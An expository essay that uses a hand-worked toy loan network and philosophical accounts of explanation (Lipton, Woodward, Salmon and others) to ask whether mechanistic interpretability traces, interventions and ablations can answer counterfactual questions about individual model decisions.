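# Can mechanistic interpretability answer counterfactual questions about model decisions?

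## Counterfactual questions and the record of a computation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a neural network computes its outputs. People want it to explain individual decisions, among other things. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loan applications, and an applicant who was refused asks why. The bank could list every calculation the network performed on the application, or it could say that the applicant would have got the loan with a slightly higher income. Both replies may be accurate, but the second describes a run of the network that did not take place.

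A counterfactual question is about what the output would have been if something had been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed making answers to such questions the standard way to explain automated decisions. In their example, a person does not get a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They observe that "explanation" in the existing literature usually means an attempt to convey an algorithm's internal state or logic, whereas a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts outside the algorithm. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal state and logic, and it is an open question whether it can also show how a decision depends on outside facts such as the applicant's income.

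### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps. A typical step multiplies incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The outputs of the steps, called activations, vary with the input. A common rule is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, originally used ReLU, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). One run of a network from input to output is called a forward pass.

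Consider a loan network with two inputs, income i and debt d, both in units of £10,000. It computes two hidden activations and a score:

h1 = ReLU(i − d)

h2 = ReLU(i − 4)

s = h1 − 3·h2

The output is approval if the score s is at least 1.5, and refusal otherwise. The weights are the fixed numbers: 1 on income and −1 on debt in h1, 1 on income in h2, 1 on h1 and −3 on h2 in the score, the constant 4, and the threshold of 1.5. The activation h1 is the amount by which income exceeds debt. The activation h2 is zero until income passes 4 and then lowers the score, as might happen if the training records held many inflated claims of high income.

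Take an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2. Income exceeds debt by 1, so h1 = 1. Income falls short of 4 by 1, so the sum entering the second unit is −1 and h2 = 0. The score is 1 − 3·0 = 1, which is below 1.5, and the output is refusal. Here is everything the network computed along the way:

| Quantity | Value at i = 3, d = 2 |
|---|---|
| Income | 3 |
| Debt | 2 |
| Sum entering the first hidden unit | 1 |
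| h1 | 1 |
| Sum entering the second hidden unit | −1 |
| h2 | 0 |
| Score s | 1 |
| Output | refusal |

The table is the trace of the forward pass, which records every value computed in the pass but not the weights. It includes the −1 for the sum entering the second unit but omits the rule "income minus 4" that produced it, and much of the dispute depends on that omission.

### What a complete record is worth

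Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the trace the "straightforward explanation" of an output. Every network has one for every input, and they point out that it amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output. A proof cannot be checked without the rules that take one line to the next, so their trace must include the operations as well as the results, which strictly makes it a trace plus weights. They still consider it a poor explanation in most cases, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

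Others had reached a similar conclusion about complete descriptions in general. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, noted that anyone who trains an image classifier has all its weights and operations and can inspect any activation, yet nobody they knew felt they understood how it worked. They argued that understanding depends on compression. A person can remember the three rules needed for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but no comparably short set of rules is known for Go. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, describe "simply print all weights" as arguably the lowest level of abstraction an explanation can have.

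The record of a model's computation can be very large. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) graphed the computation a language model performs on a single prompt. Even for a short prompt, a graph could have millions of connections. After they pruned the less influential parts, it often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model would on its own be useless for explaining its behaviour in specific contexts, because redescribing what a system does leaves open which parts cause what. The loan network helps separate this objection from the one about size. It is at the tic-tac-toe end of the scale, and anyone can read its eight-entry trace at a glance. If the applicant still can't learn something worth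 knowing from the trace, its size is not the reason.

### What mechanistic interpretability looks for

Researchers usually explain models in terms of larger, more meaningful pieces than raw traces. One such piece is a feature, a direction or unit in the activations that someone takes to represent something, such as "a known person" in a language model. In the loan network, one might label h1 "money to spare" and h2 "suspiciously high income". Barez and colleagues require more than a plausible label. The feature's activation must predict the presence of the concept, and changing that activation must affect the behaviour associated with the concept. Both labels meet that standard here, which is easier in a network with only two hidden units.

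A circuit is a part of the network said to carry out a given behaviour. For example, the route from income and debt through h1 to the score is a circuit for rewarding a surplus. Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of research on circuits. In one, researchers look for the components that reproduce a capability across a whole dataset. In the other, they ask how features combine to produce the output for a single input. The main product of this second line is the attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and their direct contributions to one another and to the output.

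Ameisen and colleagues define one feature's contribution to another as the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two. If we apply this definition to the loan network's own units at (3, 2), income contributes 3 to the first hidden unit, h1, and debt contributes −2, so h1 is 1. Then h1 contributes 1 to the score, and h2 contributes 0 × −3 = 0. A graph of these contributions uses the weights as well as the trace, but only through products of the two.

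Definitions of mechanistic interpretability differ in how much causal evidence they require. Barez and colleagues consider an analysis mechanistic if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them, for instance by deleting or replacing an activation. Recording a trace without intervening meets only the first condition. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports a stricter usage among researchers on causal methods, who define a mechanistic explanation as a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs through its internal representations.

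### Four questions about one refusal

The question "Why did the model predict this?" is vague. Madsen and colleagues list several things a person might want to know about a single prediction, including which words in the input mattered most, which training examples influenced the result, and what the model would treat as a valid opposite example. Each requires its own method. For the refused applicant, we need to distinguish four questions.

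An input counterfactual is a question about what the same network would output if its input were different. For example, to find out what would have happened if the debt had been 1, we can run the network on (3, 1), which gives h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and s = 2, so the decision is approval. Anyone who can run the network can answer such a question without knowing what is inside it.

An internal counterfactual specifies a change to an activation rather than to an input. If the income stays at 3 and the debt at 2, but h1 is set to 2 during the forward pass, the score becomes 2 and the output becomes approval. Researchers often take the substitute value from a run on another input, which is called activation patching. Here, a run on an applicant with income 4 and debt 2 would supply it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, measure the result as an indirect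 effect, the output measure with the activation at its natural value minus the same measure with the substitute in place. For the score, that is 1 − 2 = −1. They observe that much early interpretability work changed inputs, while researchers now mostly study which internal components are responsible for a behaviour.

The internal answer can be correct and still be of no use to the applicant. It shows that the refusal depended on h1. But an h1 of 2 can come from an income of 4 and a debt of 2, an income of 3 and a debt of 1, or many other pairs, and the experiment does not single out any of them.

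The smallest-change question starts with the outcome. The applicant specifies approval and asks for the smallest change that would produce it. In the loan network, changing income to 3.5 or debt to 1.5 would be enough, since either change makes both h1 and the score exactly 1.5. Which change is smaller depends on how size is measured. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) includes size in its definition, under which a counterfactual explanation must alter the system's output and should do so with as small a change as possible. One rerun of the network cannot show that a change is the smallest, because that requires a search to establish that every smaller change fails. There is also no single agreed definition of what to search for. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proves that no method can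 have certain combinations of desirable properties, and that the possible combinations lead to five different types of counterfactual.

A contrastive question asks why one outcome, the fact, occurred rather than another, the foil. Changing the foil can change the answer entirely. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) includes a toy table of arthropods in which a fly has six legs, five eyes, two wings and no sting. Suppose a classifier uses this table and labels a picture "fly". The label is "fly" rather than "beetle" because of the five eyes, since beetles have two and match flies in every other column. Bees also have five eyes, so the label is "fly" rather than "bee" because of the number of wings and the lack of a sting.

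Explanations outside classification also depend on which alternative is being considered. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), thirst explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why they drank water rather than tea.

The loan network has only two outputs, so approval is the only foil, and "why refused rather than approved?" is close to asking what would have changed the refusal to an approval, but the two questions are different. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that the answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. The answer must therefore cite a difference, but not necessarily the smallest one available.

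All four questions are about one applicant, but many experiments on model internals measure an average over many inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using the "ladder" of Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference. The bottom rung holds correlations. The middle rung holds the effects of deliberate changes, which interpretability researchers typically report as an average over a set of prompts. The top rung holds questions about whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the rung above. Miller uses the same ladder and puts "why" questions at the top, because answering them means undoing events that happened and simulating others that did not.

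Two applicants are enough to show the difference between the upper two rungs in the loan network. Setting h1 to 2 for the applicant at (3, 2) turns the refusal into an approval. For an applicant with income 5 and debt 4, whose h2 is 1, the same change gives a score of 2 − 3 = −1, which is still a refusal. The change therefore produces approval half the time. That average is correct, but it would mislead either applicant who took it as an answer about their own case.

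### Two claims in dispute

People who argue over whether a trace explains a decision are usually arguing about both whether an explanation must identify what would have changed the result, which philosophers call a difference-maker, and whether a complete trace can identify it.

The claims are independent. Someone who thinks explanations need difference-makers, and doubts that a trace reveals any, must conclude that the bank's list of calculations explains nothing, however complete it is. Someone who sees no need for difference-makers can accept the list as an explanation while agreeing that it answers no question about other incomes. The second claim also depends on what counts as the record. If the record includes the network's weights and design as well as the trace, a person can rerun the network with any income or any value of h1, and so calculate the answer to any question about a stated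 change. The eight entries in the table alone are not enough to rerun it.

There are four views on these claims. One, which draws on Miller's survey of how people explain things to each other, is that an explanation must include what would have changed the outcome, because anyone who asks "why?" has an alternative in mind. The opposing view is that a complete account of the mechanism, going step by step from cause to effect without gaps, is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a slogan for this view, that one explains "why by explaining how". Wachter and colleagues hold that counterfactual answers don't require looking inside the model, since they describe how the decision depends on its inputs. Researchers in causal interpretability, including Mueller and colleagues, look for the answers by intervening on internal variables, changing a component during the forward pass and measuring what happens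 to the output.

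## The view that an explanation must say what would have changed the outcome

A bank that lists its network's calculations gives a refused applicant many causes of the refusal. People who think an explanation must identify what made a difference to the outcome can accept that every entry on the list is a cause, but they object that the applicant still has to guess which ones mattered. Peter Lipton built much of the case for this view from everyday examples in which someone cites a real cause of an event but fails to explain it.

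### How the foil picks out a cause

A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people usually explain it by the spark alone. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton asked why only some causes explain, and noticed that the same cause can satisfy one person as an explanation but not another. A peasant in India may explain a famine by the drought, while a World Health Organization official may cite the government's failure to store enough food. Both are explaining the same famine, but they compare it with different alternatives, or foils. The drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why the famine happened in India rather than in other countries.

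An answer to such a question must meet Lipton's Difference Condition, which Lyons (2006) quotes in a review of Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation*. The condition requires that the cited cause have no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a partial paralysis that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones had it too, it does not explain the contrast, though it still caused Smith's illness.

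Lipton showed that the wording of the Difference Condition matters by comparing it with a rival condition from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis required an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. In Lewis's example, an invitation from Monash University explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford. Lipton supposes that Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it would no longer explain the choice. It would fail the Difference Condition, because the Oxford invitation corresponds to it.

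As with the famine, the explanation for the loan network's decision in the previous section depends on the comparison. The network refused the applicant, who has an income of 3 and a debt of 2. Suppose it approves a neighbour with the same income and a debt of 1, and a colleague with the same debt and an income of 4. The difference in debt explains why it refused the applicant but approved the neighbour, and the difference in income explains why it refused the applicant but approved the colleague. The trace of the applicant's forward pass is the same in both comparisons.

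These questions compare two actual people. *Contrastive Explanation* calls them bi-factual and writes them as "Why P but Q?", to distinguish them from "Why P rather than Q?", where the foil is hypothetical. Lipton thought the actual comparison often stands in for a hypothetical one. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill usually wants to know what would have been different about Smith if Smith had stayed well. That question is vague, because Smith could have stayed well in many ways. Comparing him with Jones makes it more definite by holding fixed everything the two men have in common. Similarly, the answer to "what would have been different if I had got the loan?" could be about income or debt, but comparing the applicant with the neighbour narrows it to debt because their incomes match.

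Lipton's argument also applies to explanations that prove their conclusion. Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, dominant in mid-twentieth-century philosophy of science, explains an event by deducing it from laws and starting conditions. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God hands him a complete deduction of the smoke. The deduction may be little help, since many causes of the smoke also make the car run normally, and removing one might only stop the engine. If the conclusion of a valid argument were false, at least one premise would be false too, but the argument does not show which.

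Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "straightforward explanation" of a model's output is a deduction of this kind. For the loan network, it proves that an income of 3 and a debt of 2 lead to refusal. If the network had approved the applicant with the same weights, the income or the debt must have been different, but the proof doesn't show which. Rerunning the network on other cases would be a separate calculation.

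### Woodward's questions about what would have been different

In Lipton's account, the counterfactual is implicit in the comparison with a foil. James Woodward made it part of the definition of an explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, present the account as a form of argument. The explanation gives the values of some variables, X1 to Xn, and a generalization Y = g(X1, ..., Xn), from which the actual value of the outcome Y follows. Hitchcock and Woodward require the generalization to keep holding under at least some interventions that would change the outcome, whereas Hempel would have required it to be a law of nature. An intervention is an idealised experimental change to a variable, one that affects the outcome only through that variable.

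Their example is a formula for the height of a particular plant:

height = a1 · water + a2 · fertilizer + error

The formula explains the plant's height if it correctly predicts roughly how tall the plant would have grown with more water, because it then shows what the height depends on. It can do this even though it is far from a law of nature.

For the refused applicant, whose debt is 2, one such generalization is that the score equals income minus 2. It gives the correct score both at the actual income of 3 and at 3.5, at which the applicant would have been approved. A list of the values in the trace contains no generalization, so on this account it does not explain the refusal.

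On this account, an explanation is deeper when its generalization holds under a wider range of changes. The generalization "income minus 2" is correct for incomes between 2 and 4. At an income of 5 it predicts a score of 3, but the second hidden unit is active and subtracts 3, so the actual score is 0, a refusal. A generalization that includes the second unit is correct in both cases, so it gives a deeper explanation.

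Hitchcock and Woodward describe seven ways in which one generalization can improve on another. They suggest that perhaps the most fundamental is to add a variable for something the shallower generalization holds fixed. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to the time it takes, and it fails for an object dropped on Mars. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so they cover falls on both Earth and Mars. Hitchcock and Woodward also want a generalization to hold for every small change around the actual values. A contrived formula could give the right fall time at scattered heights and the wrong time at every height between them.

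An explanation is deeper if it holds under a wider range of changes to the system under study. Covering more systems does not add depth. Hitchcock and Woodward compare two imaginary circuits of nerve cells, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. If the generalizations about both circuits hold under exactly the same interventions, neither is deeper. The same reasoning would apply to artificial networks. A researcher who finds the same circuit in ten language models has learned something about how common it is, but needs further experiments to learn what any one of the models would do under a wider range of changes.

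### The chalked cue ball

The most direct argument that a description of causes can be complete and still fail to explain comes from a dispute with Wesley Salmon, who held that to explain an event is to show how it fits into a network of causal processes and interactions. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, replied with an example from pool. A player chalks her cue with blue chalk and strikes the cue ball, which rolls into the eight ball and sinks it in the corner pocket. The strike gives the cue ball momentum and also leaves a blue spot on it. Hitchcock's argument runs as follows:

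1. On Salmon's theory, one explains the sinking of the eight ball by locating it in a network of processes, such as the rolling of the cue ball, and interactions, such as the collision.
2. A process counts as causal if it can carry a change from one place to another, and any change will do.
3. The cue ball carried both the momentum and the blue spot, and either would qualify its rolling as a causal process.
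4. The momentum was relevant to where the eight ball ended up, and the blue spot was not.
5. Someone could therefore describe the whole network correctly without showing which property of the cue ball mattered.

By then Salmon had revised his definition to require that a causal process carry a conserved quantity, one whose total stays constant in a closed system. This requirement excludes the blue spot, but Hitchcock pointed out that the ball also carries angular momentum and electric charge, which are conserved and, like the spot, irrelevant to the shot.

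The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Hitchcock supports with the counterfactual that the eight ball would have gone in even without the chalk mark. He does not define relevance as counterfactual dependence, and says only that a successful theory of explanation should make the two look roughly alike. He offers Woodward's account as an example of how to do better, since citing the chalk mark would wrongly suggest that the player would have missed without it.

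Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, conceded that "the criticism is sound". He compared his network to a map of telephone lines, which shows who is connected to whom but not what messages they send. The network is still useful because it can rule out factors that were never in the right place at the right time. But he now held that an explanation needs statistical relevance as well as a connecting process. A factor is statistically relevant if its presence or absence makes a difference to the probability of the outcome. When a baseball breaks a window, air molecules and the players' shouts also hit the glass, but observed frequencies show that these seldom break windows.

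Salmon treated a counterfactual as a limiting case of statistical relevance, and accepted it where a controlled experiment could test it. He thought counterfactuals were unfit for the purpose if people could judge them only by their intuitions about which possible worlds are closest to ours. Salmon and the counterfactual theorists therefore agreed that a map of causal connections isn't enough to pick out what was relevant, but disagreed about what to add.

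A trace has the same gap as Salmon's network, even though it records the messages as well as the lines. Suppose the loan network had a third hidden unit that copied the debt and had a weight of 0 on the score. The applicant's trace would include a value of 2 for this unit, twice the value of h1, but no entry would show that the unit was like the blue spot and had no effect on the decision. Anyone who could see the weights would notice the zero, so the objection is much stronger against a trace alone than against a trace plus weights.

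### Explaining an AI system with a rule

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, adapts Woodward's account to explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops explanations of automated decisions. Call the system b and the actual input X1. An explanation of the output b(X1) is a generalization G that meets two conditions:

G(X1) = b(X1) ± ε

G(X2) = b(X2) ± ε for at least one input X2 where b(X2) ≠ b(X1)

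Here ε is the amount of error one will accept. In words, a single rule has to cover both the actual case and a case with a different output.

This is stricter than the proposal of Wachter and colleagues, who ask only for the counterfactual case. Buijsman argues that a counterfactual on its own explains an outcome only when it suggests a rule. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" is helpful because listeners infer that glass breaks above a certain speed. "If the Earth had been heavier, the window would not have broken" can be equally true, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but it doesn't help most people understand why the window broke. Listeners may also infer the wrong rule. An applicant who hears that £35,000 would have been enough will probably assume that £50,000 would have been too, but in the loan network that is false.

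The definition also excludes several popular tools. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. Buijsman considers them useful for catching errors, but they don't show how those parts affect the output. A tool called LORE comes closer. In one example, it gives a rule for refusing a clerk with an income of 800 and a separate counterfactual in which an income above 900 leads to approval. No single rule covers both cases, so the user can't tell what happens between 800 and 900.

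Experiments with users partly support this preference for rules. In earlier studies that Buijsman cites, people who received decision rules made the most accurate predictions of a system's behaviour. In a later study of advice about insulin doses, people who saw two counterfactual cases per decision did no better than people who saw no explanation. People who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor behind the decision but no better at predicting what the system would do. The experimenters suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each applied to only one decision. The failure to improve prediction is the more serious problem for an account that defines explanation by "what if" questions.

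Buijsman judges an explanation's depth by its accuracy, its breadth and how abstract its variables are. Variable A is more abstract than variable B if B's actual value implies A's value but not the reverse. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also covers other shades of red. But a variable can be too abstract. Suppose "stimulating" means red, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to the cerebellum. "Because the card was stimulating" is true, but it explains less than "because the card was red".

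Without a demand for abstraction, the best explanation of any system would be a table listing its output for every possible input. The table would show exactly how any change to the input affects the output, but Buijsman doesn't regard it as a good explanation. Features inside a network could provide this abstraction. In the loan network, the surplus h1 is more abstract than income and debt by Buijsman's test, because many pairs of income and debt give the same surplus. It gives a more general account of the score, though an applicant deciding what to change still needs to think about income and debt.

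Buijsman favours generalizations that apply to more AI systems, whereas Hitchcock and Woodward deny that covering more objects makes an explanation deeper. If a circuit recurs across many models, that would make an explanation based on it deeper by his standard but not by theirs.

### Does every explanation need a counterfactual?

The strong version of this view is that every explanation must have counterfactual content, meaning that it answers at least one counterfactual question. The weak version is that some questions cannot be answered without such content. Hitchcock and Woodward come close to the strong version when they suggest, as a natural extension of their account, that all explanations must answer "what if" questions. They include non-causal explanations, such as explaining the stability of planetary orbits by the number of dimensions of space-time, which nobody could alter in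 an experiment.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, denies that all explanations are contrastive. The question "Why did this person get this prediction?" has no foil, and if the predictor is simple enough, describing it answers the question in full. For the loan network, the description would be its three equations and the threshold. This is a good counterexample to the idea that every explanation needs a foil, but it does not refute the strong claim, because the equations contain counterfactual information: they give the output for every possible income and debt. Räz also observes that a global account of a predictor already entails the counterfactuals, so there is no need to state them separately.

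Another of Räz's examples challenges the strong claim. A person might ask which input led to the prediction, and the answer "an income of £30,000 and a debt of £20,000" contains nothing counterfactual. Räz calls this a partial explanation, because the input is partly responsible for the output. He admits that the question is not a why-question and that counting the answer as an explanation means loosening his own definition. A defender of the strong claim can reply that the input is one ingredient of an explanation and explains nothing without a generalization. Which of them is right depends largely on what one means by "explanation". Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes a view that the wider dispute about contrast is also merely linguistic.

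Räz also has a more practical worry, that choosing a foil narrows the question and can exclude what needs explaining. An applicant who asks "Which changes to my application would have got me the loan?" takes the bank's model for granted, when the better question may be whether the bank should have used a different one. Contrasts can therefore concern the model or its training data as well as the input. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2, who is refused only because of the second hidden unit, might reasonably ask why the bank used this network rather than one without that unit, or whether training on other records would have produced the same penalty. These are still counterfactual questions, but they concern changes to things that stay fixed during a forward pass.

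Lipton did not make the strong claim, and Lyons notes that he readily conceded that his account does not cover all explanations. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Lipton considers a rabbit killed by a fox in a place with so many foxes that another would probably have caught it anyway. The size of the fox population made the difference, so it seems to explain the death better than the particular fox's movements do, though those movements seem to explain something too. Lipton tentatively suggests that an explanation of why something happened may have to cite something that made the difference, or at least that people strongly prefer one that does, while an explanation of how it happened need not. If so, a step-by-step account of a network's computation could explain well how it reached a decision without explaining why.

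Difference-makers can also be identified without counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes Michael Strevens's account, which starts from a deduction that traces the causes of an event. Strevens then removes or weakens the premises as far as possible while the event still follows from them, and whatever remains made the difference. This meets Hitchcock's demand for relevance, since the blue spot would drop out of the deduction. The pool example is therefore not enough to support the strong claim.

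In the loan network, Strevens's method reduces "income 3 and debt 2" to "income exceeds debt by less than 1.5". This guarantees refusal, because the second hidden unit can only lower the score. The reduced premise is a reasonable answer to "why was I refused?", but it does not show what would have led to approval. With debt still at 2, an income of 4 gives a surplus of 2 and the loan is approved, while an income of 5 gives a surplus of 3 and the loan is refused again. An applicant who wants to know which incomes would have been enough needs counterfactual content, in line with the weak claim.

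## The view that a complete account of the mechanism is enough

Many philosophers think that explaining an event means describing every step of the process that produced it. On this view, a refused applicant who receives the network's calculations has an explanation of the refusal. The applicant may also want to know which applications would have succeeded, but these philosophers consider that a separate question.

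### Salmon's processes and interactions

Salmon came to this view after trying to define explanation by statistics alone. *Mechanistic and Neo-mechanistic Accounts of Causation* quotes his 1977 remark that "the cause" had to go "back into 'because'". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the theory of causal processes and interactions that followed. A baseball in flight is a causal process because it can carry a mark, such as a scuff, as it travels. A moving shadow is not, because a distortion in its outline disappears unless someone keeps renewing it. A causal interaction is a meeting of two processes that changes both, such as a collision that dents two cars. A full explanation covers the processes and interactions that make up the event and those that led to it.

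Salmon distrusted counterfactuals, but this definition contains one. An unmarked baseball counts as a causal process because it would carry a scuff along with it if it were scuffed. At first he accepted this counterfactual because experiments could test it. He later replaced marks with conserved quantities, partly to avoid counterfactuals altogether, though according to the encyclopedia it is doubtful that he succeeded. Hitchcock's objection also applies to this later version.

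The later version is also hard to apply to neural networks, because it is unclear what they conserve. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) suggests that in some older designs the conserved quantity might be related to the state the network passes from one time step to the next, but leaves the question open for transformers.

A full trace of a language model does not show which other activations would have led to the same word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the same limitation in a record of a gas expanding into a larger container. Even if the record included the path of every one of the gas's 6 × 10²³ molecules, it would not show that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure.

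### Mechanisms as organised parts

From the 1990s, philosophers known as the new mechanists shifted attention from colliding objects to systems with working parts, especially in biology. They explain an effect by describing the parts that produce it, what each part does and how the parts are arranged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal approaches, a biologist explains how a nerve cell fires by describing its membrane, the channels through it, the ions on either side and the order in which the channels open and close. A clinical trial can show that a drug causes recovery without explaining how the drug works.

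The new mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model of nerve firing only a "mechanism sketch" because it gives ion channels a role without specifying how their molecules open and close. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. But Craver asks only for relevant detail, and he uses parts of Woodward's account of interventions to decide what is relevant, so his version of the view depends on counterfactuals.

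Other versions try to do without counterfactuals. On Stuart Glennan's definition, one thing causes another when a mechanism connects them. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver, in an earlier paper, avoided general theories of causation and relied on specific activities such as pushing and attracting. An artificial neuron's activities are multiplying, adding and applying a rule such as ReLU, so a list of its operations would be a natural explanation in this style.

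### Neural networks as mechanisms

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable by the standards of Salmon, the new mechanists and Hempel. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast tissue density. On their account, a new mechanist can explain one of its classifications by describing the nodes and layers, the signals they exchange, the input image and the output category. They think the explanation can stop at the network's architecture, without describing the computer chip, unless the classification turns out to depend on the hardware.

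Their explanation in Salmon's terms is less convincing. They treat each layer's operations as causal processes and the signals between layers as interactions. Salmon's examples suggest the reverse, because signals travel and meet at nodes.

Erasmus and colleagues also argue that complexity cannot make a network unexplainable. If a short list of causes explains an event, a longer, more detailed list still explains it, although fewer people will understand it. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They accept that their standard allows bad explanations. For example, adding that salt was under a hex makes an explanation of why it dissolved worse, but it is still an explanation. They think Woodward's preference for "deeper or more satisfying" explanations is likewise about quality, not whether a network is explainable.

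This reply narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it. If the bank's list is an explanation but a bad one, the applicant still needs a better one, and Lipton and Woodward can present their requirements as what would make it better.

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study trained networks as biologists study organisms. They think that finding which changes to an input would alter a decision is "only a small part of the story". Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters across five layers. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back towards the input. They concluded that early filters combine into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into full curves.

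Olah and colleagues also tested this account. To check whether the neurons were detecting particular curved objects, they showed them artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference to the neurons' responses. They then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the algorithm they had described. Its responses to the same images were very similar to those of the original.

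Unlike a trace, the resulting account describes how the circuit responds to curves in general, and the researchers needed many inputs to establish it. Kästner and Crook value such accounts partly because good ones can help people answer counterfactual questions and predict what a network will do in new situations. They cite CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

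Ayonrinde and Jaburi include Salmon's approach in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. Its explanations must:

- concern the model itself, rather than the larger software system around it
- refer to real entities
- give a continuous causal chain from cause to effect
- be open to refutation.

They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if, over some set of inputs, it not only gives the same outputs as the model but also has intermediate values that closely match the model's activations, layer by layer.

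This measure of faithfulness does not require intervening on the model, but their test for what an activation represents does. The test resembles Barez and colleagues' standard for features, but it also requires that inserting the activation from another run can make the network respond as if, for example, an applicant's debt were different. A chain of numbers can therefore be complete without counterfactuals, but labelling one of them "debt" requires experiments on runs that would not otherwise have happened.

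### A cause whose removal changes nothing

The best argument for the mechanical view comes from cases in which an event would have happened even without its cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Her rock broke the bottle, even though the breaking does not depend on her throw. Philosophers call this preemption. If both rocks had hit at once, and either alone would have shattered the bottle, it would have been a case of overdetermination.

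A small network can behave in the same way as the two throwers:

h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(x − h1)

y = h1 + h2

The following table shows what happens at x = 1 when an experimenter removes units by setting them to zero.

| Run | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can see from the normal run and the formula for y that h1 supplied the whole output. Someone who instead removes one unit at a time would see no change in the output, and might conclude that neither unit matters. Trying other inputs would not help, because y equals ReLU(x) with or without h1.

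The example is a strong objection to using removal alone to test which component produced the output, but a different intervention gives the right answer. If the experimenter removes h1 while holding h2 at its actual value of 0, the output falls to 0. This measures the direct effect of h1, with the rest of the network held fixed.

The trace also doesn't show that the network has a backup, because it records a 0 for h2, just as it would for a unit that never does anything. An engineer who wants to know whether the network would still work without h1 needs the result of the removal experiment.

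### Compensation in language models

Language models also compensate when researchers remove components, an effect called self-repair. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given a text in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, help write the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model's score for the correct name normally exceeds its score for the other name by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as removing each one alone, added together.

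Gong and colleagues proved that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model. The two can have the same activation, the same effect when removed, and the same influence on the output when their activations change slightly. To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and look for heads whose effect grows when the main heads are gone. Their method ranks a known backup above another head chosen at random about 94% of the time. The best method they tested that uses only the intact model does so about 67% of the time.

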